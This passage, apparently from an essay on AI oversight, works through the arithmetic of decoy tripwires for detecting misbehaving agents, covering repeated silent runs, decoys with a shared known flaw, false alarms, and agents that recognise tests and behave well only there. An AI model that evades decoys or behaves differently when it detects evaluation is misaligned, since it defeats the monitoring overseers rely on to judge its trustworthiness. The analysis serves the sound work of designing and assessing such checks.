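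Repeated runs that trigger no tripwire are stronger evidence of good behavior than a single one if the runs are independent. With a 22% chance of catching a misbehaving agent on each run, ten silent runs multiply the odds that the agent is misbehaving by about 0.08, the same as one silent run with a 92% chance. But if the decoys share a flaw that nine in ten misbehaving agents know about, no number of silent runs from one agent can bring the odds below 0.9 times their starting value. A 10% suspicion would then never drop below about 9%.

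False alarms weaken the evidence further. If the task is broad enough that a well-behaved agent has a 50% chance of touching a decoy, silence at a 92% hit rate multiplies the odds by 0.16 instead of 0.08. An alarm multiplies them by only 1.84, compared with 920 if well-behaved agents touched a decoy in just 0.1% of runs.

All of this concerns what the agent did in one run, but a company testing a new agent usually wants to know what it would do later, in real work. Evaluation awareness makes a silent test, one in which no tripwire goes off, much less useful for predicting that. Suppose a bad agent would misbehave in every real run, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Even if the tripwires catch 92% of misconduct, the agent has only about a 9% chance of setting one off in a test. A silent test then multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by about 0.91, which lowers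 a 10% probability only to about 9%. If the same agent can't recognise the decoys in a real account, one silent run there would lower the probability from 10% to 0.9%.
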